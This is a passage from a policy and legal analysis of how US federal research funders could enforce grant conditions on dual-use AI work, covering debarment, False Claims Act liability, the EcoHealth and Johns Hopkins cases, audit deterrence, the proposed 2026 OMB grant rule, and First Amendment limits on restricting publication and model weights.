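| Terminated award | The grant ends early | A breach of the terms, or another ground that the terms allow | It can object if the ground is a breach |
| Ineligibility for one program | No new or continued money from that program | A breach that added conditions can't fix | It can object and submit evidence |
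| Government-wide debarment | No new grants or contracts from any federal agency, with few exceptions | Serious misconduct, shown to be more likely than not | It can contest the debarment before it takes effect |

The agency that made the award decides on every penalty except debarment, which belongs to a debarring official whom the agency head designates.

Agencies are supposed to try adding conditions to a grant before they cut its funding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific conditions*, they may consider a recipient's compliance history and its ability to meet the award's goals when deciding whether to add them. In 2018, NIH imposed conditions on Duke University because it was concerned about the university's handling of research misconduct. Duke's researchers had to get approval before changing their grants and submit detailed budgets even for small grants. An AI funder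 could similarly require a university to submit every model for outside testing before release.

*Remedies for noncompliance*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lets the agency act if added conditions would not solve the problem. The agency may withhold payments, refuse to cover the cost of the noncompliant work, suspend or terminate the award, or withhold further money from the project or program. The rule sets no standard of proof for these steps. Under eCFR's *Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals*, the agency must let the recipient object and submit information, but must hold a hearing only if another law or regulation requires one.

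Withholding payments works best when the recipient can still fix the problem, such as by filing a late report or setting up a missing committee. A university can't recall a student's model weights once strangers have copied them, so an AI funder should use this penalty early, for instance by paying nothing until the committee exists.

Termination for a serious breach also affects the university's standing with other funders. According to eCFR's *Termination*, the agency must record the termination in SAM.gov, a government database that agencies consult before making awards. The agency must first wait until the university has used up its chances to object or has gone 30 days without announcing an appeal.

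Debarment is much broader, because under eCFR's *OMB Guidelines to Agencies on Government-Wide Debarment and Suspension (Nonprocurement)*, exclusion by one agency applies across the government and extends to procurement contracts. It usually lasts up to three years, though the debarring official can make it longer. Existing awards may continue, and an agency head can make a written exception for a particular new award.

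The debarring official needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the misconduct is more likely than not, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is the standard of proof in a debarment action?*. A conviction or civil judgment meets this standard. While the case continues, an official can suspend the organization itself from new awards with only "adequate evidence" and a need for immediate action, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *When may the suspending official issue a suspension?*. The official usually hears objections after a suspension takes effect but must hear them before imposing a debarment, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Principles Relating to Suspension and Debarment Actions* explains.

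An agency can debar an organization only if it finds that the organization is not "presently responsible", meaning that the government can't safely do business with it now. It may not debar anyone as punishment. If the student's university had already replaced the officials involved and repaired its review system, it would have a good argument for keeping its eligibility, which makes debarment an awkward way to deter others. The 2026 biology policy's ineligibility of up to five years looks more like a punishment, but the policy has no procedure for imposing it. An AI funder that wanted a similar penalty should specify who decides, what they must prove and how the university can respond.

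Sahoo and colleagues skip most of these steps. They would cut off an institution's future funding whether it filed a record late or released a dangerous model. Their sample regulation restores eligibility once the institution complies, which works better for a late record but does little about a model that has been released.

### When a false attestation becomes fraud

The penalties above mostly affect future funding. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover three times the money it has already paid, plus a penalty for each false claim. A university is liable if it knowingly makes a false statement that is material to a payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the university need not intend to defraud anyone. A dean could be liable for signing an attestation without asking what the student is building, but probably not for reaching the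 wrong conclusion after asking sensible questions.

A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision to pay, or could influence it. A false attestation about a dangerous model would probably be material if the funder would have withheld the grant on learning the truth, while a wrong room number would not. The US government's biology policy requires recipients to confirm that compliance is material, which would help prosecutors but not settle the question. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that labeling a requirement as a condition of payment is not enough, and that the government weakens its case if it knows about a violation and keeps paying. An AI funder that routinely ignored false attestations would therefore have trouble convincing a court that a later one was material.

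The government's loss is harder to measure when the science is sound but the attestation is false. In 2012, a federal appeals court let the government recover three times the full value of some grant payments to Cornell's medical college, because the training program the government had funded was not the one Cornell described. If a court applied that reasoning to a false attestation on a $1 million AI grant, the university could owe more than $3 million, though it might argue that taxpayers received the research they paid for.

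A private person, including an insider, can bring these cases on the government's behalf and in most successful cases receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke, sued the university over a technician's fabricated data on the lungs of mice. According to the government, the data had appeared in applications and reports for 30 grants from NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency. Duke settled in March 2019 for $112.5 million, of which Thomas received $33.75 million.

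That is a strong incentive for a research assistant who knows that an attestation is false. But the Supreme Court held in 2000 that private people can't use the act to sue a state, and many public universities legally count as part of their state. An insider could therefore sue Stanford but probably not the University of California. A federal judge in Florida also held in 2024 that insider suits are unconstitutional, although other courts have upheld them. The Duke case concerned fabricated data, so investigators could compare published numbers with laboratory records. Proving that someone knew a model was dangerous would be harder, especially if the attestation used a term as vague as "substantial risk".

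### EcoHealth Alliance and Johns Hopkins

On January 17, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services debarred EcoHealth Alliance and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. EcoHealth was a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases spread from animals to people. It had passed some of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses.

The grant terms required EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. The department found that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, had submitted a progress report nearly two years late, and had not produced the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks when NIH asked. EcoHealth disputed this, arguing that it had described the experiment in an earlier report and that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the late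 one.

The late report was due in September 2019, but the department did not suspend EcoHealth until May 2024. It had imposed a ten-year debarment on the Wuhan institute in September 2023. If an AI funder took five years to act on a late report, the model involved would probably no longer be in use.

NIH had tried to act faster in April 2020, when it terminated EcoHealth's grant amid political pressure over the origins of COVID-19. It reversed the termination that July but immediately suspended the award. The department's inspector general later found the termination improper, partly because NIH had not given a valid reason or told EcoHealth how to appeal. The slower process at least gave EcoHealth an account of the charges and a chance to answer them.

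The government moved much faster at Johns Hopkins University. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer in an asthma study, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium. On July 19, the federal office that oversees research on people suspended nearly all federally funded human-subjects research at the university's medical school and several affiliates. It did so by suspending the institutions' assurance, the written promise of compliance that such research requires. Officials found that the researchers and the ethics board had missed published evidence that the chemical could damage lungs, and that the board did not discuss most new studies individually at its meetings.

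The suspension halted more than 2,000 studies, although researchers could continue treatment where stopping would harm a participant. Johns Hopkins protested that the suspension was unnecessary. Within days, officials accepted a plan to correct the problems and let research resume in stages. They had shown that they were willing to stop work at a leading university, but also that a long suspension would be hard to maintain.

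Routine checks of the research did not uncover any of these problems. Those at Johns Hopkins came to light after someone died, and Duke began examining its technician's data after finding that she had stolen money. NIH pressed EcoHealth for its missing annual report only in July 2021, after the pandemic had brought intense scrutiny of the Wuhan research. These are prominent cases, so they don't show how often audits find smaller breaches, but a funder that relied on annual reports would have missed much of what went wrong in them.

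In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a more basic weakness in the 2017 framework for risky pathogen research. The framework left funders to decide which projects they "reasonably anticipated" would create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, but the Department of Health and Human Services had not given them a standard for interpreting those words. GAO concluded that funders could apply the rule inconsistently and that the department could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. GAO also wanted the department to tell researchers and the public more about how the reviews worked and who conducted them.

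Vague terms make enforcement difficult too. If two competent officials can disagree about whether a project needed review, an agency will struggle to prove that a researcher lied by saying it did not.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the funder audits a quarter of all negative attestations, the maximum in the 2026 biology policy, and auditors recognize 60% of the false ones they examine. The chance of catching a false attestation is then 0.25 × 0.60, or 15%.

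If a lie has a 15% chance of being caught, a researcher who cares only about the expected money will lie unless the loss from being caught is more than about 6.7 times the gain from lying (1/0.15). This assumes that the researcher keeps the gain even if caught.

For example, a laboratory might make a false attestation to avoid a three-month review, and value avoiding it at $100,000. The potential loss would have to exceed about $670,000 to deter this, so the threat of losing a $750,000 grant should be enough. This depends heavily on the quality of the audits.

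| Arrangement | Chance of catching a false attestation | Loss needed to deter a $100,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter audited, 60% recognized | 15% | $670,000 |
| A quarter audited, 20% recognized | 5% | $2 million |
| 5% audited, 60% recognized | 3% | $3.3 million |
| A quarter audited, 60% recognized, and insiders independently report 20% of lies | 32% | $310,000 |

Insiders make a large difference, even though most of them stay silent in this example. Protecting a research assistant who speaks up may be cheaper for a funder than hiring enough auditors to achieve the same effect.

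Triple damages on the $750,000 grant would come to $2.25 million, enough to deter the lie in every row except the one with a 5% audit rate. But the university would normally pay the damages, while the researcher gets most of the benefit of avoiding the review. Agencies may also be reluctant to impose penalties. If they punished only half of those they caught, the chance of punishment in the original example would fall to 7.5%, and the loss would have to exceed 13 times the gain to deter the lie.

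Researchers also care about their reputations, and most are presumably unwilling to lie on a federal form. Larger penalties won't make researchers notice a danger they have honestly missed. In those cases, the audit is useful mainly because it might find the danger in time.

### Why AI work may be harder to audit

The recognition rate for AI may be lower than 60%. A biology laboratory has freezers, equipment, purchase records and samples that an inspector can test. Even if a microbiologist hides or destroys a sample, growing a dangerous virus takes a suitable room and supplies. The student could train his model on a rented computer, keep a copy at home and show the auditor a harmless version. If he made the dangerous version in a few days, the electricity and computing costs would be hard to notice in a university's accounts.

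Because model weights can be copied, a university could delete a model from its servers and truthfully report the deletion while a former student still had the weights. Finding no dangerous model on the university's computers would therefore not show that nobody had made one.

Digital work has some advantages for an auditor. Computers can record which data a team used, when it trained a model and who downloaded the result. An auditor can also run new tests on a saved model without the danger to people nearby that comes with testing a pathogen. But these advantages depend on the team using computers that keep such records. A funder could require grantees to train higher-risk models on approved computers, have someone outside the laboratory keep the logs, and preserve a secure copy of each finished model. This would make it harder to swap models before an inspection, but it would not stop a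 researcher determined to work elsewhere, so the funder would still need insiders to report such work.

### Punishing a university for one researcher

Under the 2026 biology policy, agencies may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole institution. The government-wide debarment rules also let an official attribute an employee's misconduct to an organization, for example if it happened in the course of the employee's duties.

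The argument for penalizing universities as well as researchers is that universities can supervise research much more closely than a funder in Washington can. They control the laboratories, hire the staff and receive the money. If only the researcher faced a penalty, the university might prefer not to ask about the work, since a review would delay a publication that benefits them both. The risk of losing its own funding gives the university a reason to train its staff, question odd attestations and inspect computer logs.

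Cutting off a large university because of one virus model would also be unfair to people who had nothing to do with the breach, since it would stop cancer trials and leave other students without salaries. The government knows this, which makes the threat hard to believe. EcoHealth was a small organization that depended heavily on federal money, and few members of Congress stood to lose an important local employer when it became ineligible. A large university has many more defenders. An agency whose only penalty is to end hundreds of grants will often do nothing.

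Harsh collective punishment can also discourage reporting. A laboratory manager who discovers the student's release might tell the funder if the likely result is a safety review, but she will be more reluctant if it could close her own laboratory. Some of the people most likely to notice a breach therefore have the most to lose by reporting it. The policy's 24-hour reporting rule worsens this conflict because agencies can also penalize an institution for failing to recognize a danger that nobody anticipated. Even an immediate report could be used as evidence that someone should have noticed the danger sooner.

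A better arrangement would base the penalty on what the university did. If it had trained the student, kept proper records and reported the release promptly, the funder could require changes only in his laboratory. If senior officials had ignored warnings, the funder could stop new AI awards to the department until an outside reviewer had checked its review system. The funder could reserve debarment for an institution that concealed a serious breach or kept repeating it. This would give the laboratory manager less reason to keep quiet about a release while preserving the university's incentive to police itself.

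### The proposed 2026 grant rules

The proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance would let agencies avoid much of this process. Currently, an agency can terminate a grant when the recipient breaks its terms. It can also terminate a grant that no longer serves program goals or agency priorities, but only if the award's terms provide for this and the law allows it. Agencies' use of that second ground in 2025 led to many lawsuits.

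The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would require nearly all discretionary awards, meaning those where the agency chooses the recipients, to allow termination whenever the agency finds it in its interest. The grounds would include, but not be limited to, an award no longer serving program goals, the agency's priorities or "the national interest" as they stand on the day of termination. The agency would not have to prove wrongdoing, but it would have to briefly summarize its reasons, not just cite the rule. It would generally cover allowable costs up to the date of termination.

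The proposal would also let agencies order a recipient to stop work temporarily. Contracting officers can already halt a contractor's work for 90 days in a similar way. The stop-work power is the most useful part of the proposal for dual-use AI. If a model unexpectedly showed a dangerous ability halfway through training, the funder could pause the project and have the model tested without first accusing the laboratory of breaking a rule.

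The Office of Management and Budget argues that government contracts have long allowed termination for convenience and that agencies should not have to keep paying for projects that no longer serve the public. It also says applicants would know the terms before accepting the money. In *FAS Comment RE*, a response to the proposal, the Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers hire staff and enroll students on the assumption that they can finish if they follow the rules. The federation wants OMB to drop the change or, failing that, to require 90 days' notice, a right to appeal and a written finding based on specific facts.

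The proposal would keep the hearing rights of recipients accused of breaking the rules, and the current regulation doesn't guarantee a hearing to anyone else. The American Hospital Association therefore overstates the change when it says the proposal would eliminate existing appeals processes (Singh, 2026, *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*). But agencies could more easily choose a ground for termination that brings no right to a hearing, which would weaken the protection.

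OMB's reason for denying hearings in these cases is that recipients are poorly placed to present facts about an agency's priorities. That is sensible when an agency has decided to spend less on robotics, but not when it ends a grant because it believes a model is dangerous, since the people who built the model may be able to show that it is not.

The broad power could also undermine a reporting duty. Suppose the student's professor notices that the model has learned something alarming and tells the funder within 24 hours, as the terms require. Under the proposal, the agency could then terminate the grant without a hearing or any finding against her. Other researchers would learn that reporting a problem can end their funding. A funder that wants honest reports should promise in the award that a prompt report will not by itself be a reason for termination. The funder could still stop the dangerous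 work.

Congress has blocked the rule, and any substantially similar rule from OMB, until December 11. The 2024 version of the guidance stays in force meanwhile, and agencies can still terminate grants under existing terms, as Nonprofit Brief notes.

Some agencies have tried to adopt parts of the proposal anyway. In November, more than 100 organizations complained to Congress that NSF and the Education Department had proposed similar rules and that the Department of Energy was among the agencies adding parts of OMB's text to their grant policies, according to Knott's (2026) *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*. NSF then removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal. AIBS, an association of biologists, urges Congress in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* to renew the block and make clear that it covers individual agencies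 too.

Congress will probably pass another stopgap to keep the government open into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If that bill leaves out the block on OMB's final rule, OMB could issue the rule as soon as the current block expires, though opponents would probably sue.

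## What the law allows a funder to demand

A lawsuit over the OMB rule would partly concern what terms the government can attach to its funding, and the same law would apply to a grant condition on dual-use AI. Broadly, a funder can set many conditions on the project it pays for but far fewer on what the researchers say elsewhere.

### Paying for a program and controlling its recipients

The Constitution allows Congress to tax and spend for the "general Welfare", which includes the power to make sure that recipients use the money as Congress intended. A university that objects to a condition usually has no remedy except to turn down the grant. But the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the conditions the government can set. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government can't deny people a benefit for exercising their right to free speech, even if they aren't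 entitled to the benefit.

The doctrine did not help the family planning clinics in the Supreme Court case *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). In 1988, the Department of Health and Human Services had barred federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, referring them to abortion providers or advocating abortion. A clinic could still do these things with other money, but had to keep them physically and financially separate from the funded project. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four, reasoning that the government had merely chosen to pay for one activity and not another, and that clinics and their staff were free to discuss abortion outside the project.

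Congress went further in a 2003 law on HIV and AIDS. It barred groups from using the law's money to promote prostitution and required nearly every group that took the money to have a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because a public stand would make it harder to work with prostitutes on prevention. They challenged only the policy requirement and won six to two at the Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Unlike a clinic, which can move its abortion counseling to a separate building, an organization can't oppose prostitution in its federal work and stay neutral the rest of the time without looking hypocritical.

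The majority distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from those that "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". It admitted that the line is "hardly clear", because officials can describe a program broadly enough to include almost any condition. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, seeing no coercion because any group could refuse the money. He also argued that a federal grant frees a group's own funds for purposes the government opposes. The majority replied that the government had not shown that its money simply replaced private money. An AI funder might share Scalia's worry about a laboratory that uses NSF's money for its computers and a company's money for a riskier model.

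This decision is a problem for any funder that, like Sahoo and colleagues, wants to stop the militarization of AI. The funder can decline to pay for weapons research, but it probably can't require a university to adopt a policy opposing military AI, because that would make the grant conditional on a belief.

Funders have more leeway to set conditions on conduct than on speech. *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reproduces much of a 2006 Supreme Court decision about law schools that wanted to keep out military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress had told universities to give the recruiters the same access as other employers or lose certain federal funds. The law schools argued that this violated their freedom of speech, but the Court ruled against them 8–0. It said the law affected what schools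 had to do, not what they could say, and they could still criticize the military. It also reasoned that because Congress could have ordered universities to admit the recruiters, it could make access a condition of funding.

The recruiter case shows that a condition can reach well beyond the funded project, because admitting recruiters had nothing to do with the research the money supported. But Congress wrote that condition itself and could rely on its broad power to raise armies. An agency that created an AI condition on its own would have neither advantage.

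### The artificial heart contract

The closest precedent for review before publication is a lawsuit over a medical research contract. In August 1989, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, invited proposals for a five-year study of an artificial heart device at two institutions, with about $1.5 million for each. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon, submitted a proposal, but Stanford objected to a confidentiality clause that the institute wanted in the contract. After negotiations failed in the summer of 1990, the institute gave the contract to St. Louis University, which apparently did not object to the clause, and Stanford sued.

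The clause covered preliminary findings that might threaten public health by misleading people, or that might have "adverse effects" on the public or the agency. Researchers had to give 45 days' notice before publishing such findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a written claim with the same officer, who had another 60 days to decide it. After that, their only option was to go to court.

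In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Stanford. He treated the clause as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before publication, which courts allow only in exceptional cases. He added that a temporary restraint is still a restraint. Under that reasoning, a funder would not avoid the problem by delaying publication instead of banning it. The government conceded that it could not have imposed the clause on scientists it did not fund. Greene therefore had to decide whether the funding made a difference, and why *Rust*, decided four months earlier, did not settle the matter in the government's favor.

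Greene's main answer was that the clause restricted the researchers and not just the project. A doctor at a family planning clinic could discuss abortion after work, but Oyer's team could not discuss their preliminary findings even on their own time or with anyone else's money. The government could reply that the findings came from the project it was paying for. Greene believed officials would have to examine the researchers' thoughts to tell whether an idea came from the project or from their general knowledge of the field. This is convincing for a conference talk about artificial hearts but less so for a trained AI model, because officials can check computer logs to see which grant paid for the training.

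Greene also relied on a passage in *Rust* in which the Supreme Court had said that the government may not use vague or overbroad funding conditions to control speech at universities. He found the clause hopelessly vague because it was unclear who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, when the contracting officer apparently wasn't a scientist, and how likely and serious a threat to health had to be. He reasoned that a prudent researcher would publish only what the officer had cleared. He ordered the institute to award Stanford the contract without the clause.

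According to the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. District Court Rules Against Censorship of Research Data*, one of the university's lawyers called the case "significant for all research universities". The case is significant, but a single trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, or even other judges of the same court, and no appeals court seems to have reviewed this one. Later Supreme Court decisions support it only in part. The 2013 HIV decision strengthens the distinction between a project and the people who run it. But in 1998 the Court upheld a law requiring the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" when choosing whom to fund, and said vagueness matters less when the government acts as a patron. That case was about choosing artists, not censoring them afterwards, so Greene's reasoning could still hold. A university challenging an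 AI approval clause would cite his opinion, but would still have to persuade the judge that Greene was right.

### Notice, authority and public comment

A condition can also fail for reasons unrelated to speech. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that when Congress attaches conditions to money for the states, it must word them clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. Courts apply similar reasoning to other grants, which resemble contracts. Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award* reports a July 2026 decision in Massachusetts that the administration could not use a policy change to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them. An AI funder should therefore put a new duty into new awards, or add it to existing awards when it provides new money, as NSF did with its harassment rule.

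The amount of money at risk can also matter, at least for states. In 1987, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012, it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the program. A state university might use the 2012 decision to challenge a rule that put all its federal funding at risk over one AI model. A private university would have a harder time making that argument, because the decision protects the states' independence.

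Agencies also need authority from Congress. Stanford argued that no statute authorized the confidentiality clause, and Greene rejected this because the department had broad power to make contracts. A judge today might be less willing to accept that reasoning, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The government had won the statutory half of *Rust* through that deference. NSF has firm authority to ask applicants about the risks of their work, because the CHIPS and Science Act requires it to. NSF would have to rely on its general power to award grants to justify a committee with a veto.

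An agency also cannot ignore Congress's instructions to spend money. In August 2026, the First Circuit federal appeals court backed an order to unfreeze money that Congress had approved for infrastructure, agriculture and climate programs, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Agrees Feds Can't Block Climate, Infrastructure Funds*. The court, whose territory includes Massachusetts and Rhode Island, thought the nonprofits that sued would probably show that the cuts were unlawful.

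Federal agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations and consider public comments, but the law exempts rules about grants. The Department of Health and Human Services promised in 1971 to invite comments anyway, but withdrew that promise in early 2025. A separate law on paperwork does require a comment period before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people, which would cover most attestation forms. An AI funder should invite comments on the whole rule even where it doesn't have to, because computer scientists would quickly spot a definition that covers too much, and the funder would learn of the problem before a lawsuit.

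### Grant terminations since 2025

Many recent lawsuits concern terminated grants, and they show how hard it can be to get money back from an agency that acted unlawfully.

In 2025, NIH terminated hundreds of grants that it associated with topics such as diversity and gender identity. Researchers and states sued, and that June a federal judge in Massachusetts found that NIH had not given reasoned explanations for the terminations or for the policy documents behind them. In August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let NIH withhold the money, about $783 million, while the appeal continued. It reasoned that claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. A different majority of five left the ruling against the policy documents in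 place, with only Justice Amy Coney Barrett in both majorities. In December, NIH settled another part of the case by agreeing to give stalled applications its ordinary scientific review.

An agency can lose a lawsuit over its policy and still withhold the grant money, at least for a while. The Court of Federal Claims can order the government to pay what it owes, but it usually can't order an agency to restart a project. A laboratory that wins there after two years may have no staff left. It may also need one lawsuit to overturn the policy and another to recover the money, and a statute can prevent it from pursuing both at once if they rest on overlapping facts.

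This division also gives agencies a reason not to put their policies in writing. First Circuit judges repeatedly suggested in September 2026 that the administration had deliberately avoided writing its policies down before it began closing programs, so that courts could not review its decisions, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts*. A written standard for dangerous AI models would give a university a definite rule to follow, but also one it could challenge.

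Harvard has done better so far because it could argue that the government was punishing it for speech. In April 2025, the university rejected the administration's demands for changes to how it was run. The government froze its research funding and then terminated its grants, citing antisemitism on campus. That September, Judge Allison Burroughs found the cuts were illegal retaliation. She saw little connection between the research and discrimination against Jews, according to Casey and Thanawala (2026), in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*. Her order restored the funding, but she left it to the Court of Federal Claims to decide whether the termination letters were arbitrary.

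The government appealed, and the First Circuit heard the case on October 5, 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) puts the sum at stake at nearly $2.7 billion. The government's lawyer cited Barrett's opinion and argued that the whole dispute was about contracts, so Burroughs had no power to decide it. He said the grant terms let the government stop paying "for any policy reason". Harvard's lawyer answered that the university wanted an order to stop the government from withholding funds as retaliation, not a refund. The three judges sounded skeptical of the government. Judge Sandra Lynch pointed out that the government had accused Harvard of indifference to antisemitism without an investigation or findings, although civil rights law requires a hearing and a finding before an agency cuts funding for discrimination. The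 court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

If Harvard wins, a university that can show retaliation will keep the quicker route to recovering its money, while one that can show only that the agency reasoned badly will probably have to go to the Court of Federal Claims. Whether or not Harvard wins, an AI funder should expect disputes about its motives. Suppose the Department of Energy ignores a university's missing attestations for two years, then terminates its AI grants a week after its professors criticize the department. The missing attestations are a breach, but a judge could easily conclude that they were an excuse. The department's case would be much stronger if it had enforced the rule consistently and had test results showing why the university's models worried it.

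### Code and model weights as speech

Whether the First Amendment protects a trained model affects how far a funder can restrict its release. The nearest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a license under the arms export rules. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

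This protection has limits. In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed, so the government did not need as strong a reason for it.

No court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, while a file of weights contains billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anybody can read directly. An argument for treating weights as speech is that scientists exchange them to show that their results are real, and some researchers study the numbers to find out how a model works. But even if a court counted weights as speech, it would probably follow the DVD case and ask whether the restriction was aimed at the model's function. The recruiter case also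 helps the government. The Supreme Court said there that people can't turn conduct into speech merely by talking about it, so describing a model in a paper wouldn't necessarily make releasing its weights expression.

A condition that keeps the weights of the graduate student's virus model private is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than one that stops him from publishing his paper. A condition that restricts his code falls somewhere in between, because the code both explains the method and lets other people repeat it.

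### Four conditions, ranked

The table ranks four conditions that a funder might impose, from the safest to the most vulnerable in court.

| Condition | Legal risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Identify dual-use work in the funded project | Low | The definition may be too vague to enforce |
| Submit that work to a committee | Low to moderate | Researchers need permission to investigate a subject |
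| Obtain approval before publishing | High | It is a prior restraint |
| Follow the same rules in privately funded work | Very high | The funder is controlling speech it does not pay for |

A funder can ask what it is paying for, so the first condition is fairly safe. The funder should ask for facts, such as whether the student's model can predict which virus variants evade a vaccine. It should not make him declare that such models are wrong, because the anti-prostitution pledge failed for requiring that kind of declaration. A vague question does little harm if a wrong answer leads only to a phone call, but the 2026 biology policy combines the vague term "substantial risk" with a penalty of up to five years without funding. A researcher who lost her grants under that wording could reasonably complain that she never had fair notice of what it meant.

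Requiring a committee's approval is more controversial. Hamburger (2004) argues in *The New Censorship* that the existing ethics boards for research on people violate the First Amendment. A professor needs a board's permission even to ask people about their political opinions, which Hamburger compares to the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England. The American Association of University Professors, which usually defends academic freedom, took the opposite view in 2001, saying that scholars have no right to federal money without promising to protect the people they study. Hamburger replies that the government may choose which research to fund, but that this doesn't entitle it to set up a licensing system across the country's universities.

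Hamburger's argument is strongest for interviews and surveys, where the research consists mostly of talking. Training a model looks more like conduct, and a committee that required secure storage for the student's data would be regulating his conduct rather than his speech. A judge would also hesitate to accept an argument that could end the boards universities have run as a grant condition since 1966. The legal risk grows if the committee can reject a project because its findings might be embarrassing. A funder should list the dangers the committee may consider and tell it to ignore a project's likely conclusions.

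Requiring approval before publication would face the objection that defeated the government in the Stanford case, apart from any conflict with Directive 189. The funder would have better arguments than the heart institute did, because a court would take instructions for causing a pandemic more seriously than the institute's worry that early results might give patients false hope. The government could also cite the Supreme Court's 1980 decision against a former CIA officer who published a book without the review he had agreed to. But that officer had taken a job with access to state secrets, while the student is working on a university campus with genetic data that may be public.

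The funder could improve its chances by requiring approval only for a short list of capabilities and setting a firm deadline, after which researchers could publish if it had not responded. It could also copy a safeguard from a 1965 film censorship case, in which the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and justify the ban. Under the heart institute's clause, the researchers had to sue instead. These changes would address much of Greene's complaint about vagueness, but not his objection that the clause restricted researchers beyond the project. To meet that objection, the funder would have to cover only results it paid for, or restrict the weights and not the paper.

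The last condition is the riskiest because it would extend the approval rule to papers the government did not fund. The government's lawyers conceded in the Stanford case that it could not restrain scientists it did not fund, and a small grant to the same laboratory would do little to strengthen its case. In 1984, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred public broadcasters with federal grants from airing editorials. The law applied even to a station that got 1% of its budget from the government and wanted to use private money for its editorials.

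A milder version could survive. The 2026 biology policy makes universities evaluate and report privately funded research but does not prohibit any of it. An AI funder could ask a university to report risky models that a company had paid for. The university might object that the company's plans are confidential, but it would remain free to publish. A duty to store all dangerous weights securely, whoever paid for the training, would go further but would still mostly concern conduct. Under the reasoning of the recruiter case, it could be a valid grant condition if Congress could impose it directly. An agency would need a statute to be reasonably sure of winning, and a Congress willing to pass one would have little reason to exempt companies that take no grants.

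## How much AI research grant conditions reach, and how researchers respond

Until Congress passes such a statute, grant conditions bind only the institutions that take public money. American universities depend on that money for most of their computing research, while the companies that build the leading AI models hardly need it.

### Federal money and company money

Federal agencies had an estimated $2.36 billion for programs devoted to AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Another $1.83 billion went to AI work inside other computing programs, such as robotics and data analysis. The total of about $4.2 billion was 7% more than the year before.

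| Funder | AI programs ($ millions) | AI work in other programs ($ millions) | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 289 | 976 | 1,265 |
| NSF | 549 | 341 | 890 |
| DOE, including its nuclear security agency | 481 | 165 | 646 |
| DARPA | 324 | None listed | 324 |
| Other defense offices | 430 | 101 | 531 |
| All federal agencies | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 |

NSF, DARPA and DOE account for about 44% of the total. Sahoo and colleagues do not name NIH among their funders, yet it spends more on AI than any of those three. NIH is also likely to sponsor biological models like the graduate student's, so an AI condition that left it out would have a large gap.

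Companies spend far more than the federal government. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, more than the federal total for all AI research in 2025. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, though this isn't a research budget, because much of it paid for data centers that also run Meta's ordinary business. Still, a company spending on that scale has little reason to change its plans for a $1 million grant.

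By contrast, the federal government paid for 66% of the $3.96 billion that universities spent on research in computer and information sciences in fiscal year 2024, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, a table from NCSES, the government's science statistics center. Businesses paid for only 5%, and the universities covered 22% themselves. The federal share across all fields was 55%, so computing research depends on federal money more than university research as a whole does.

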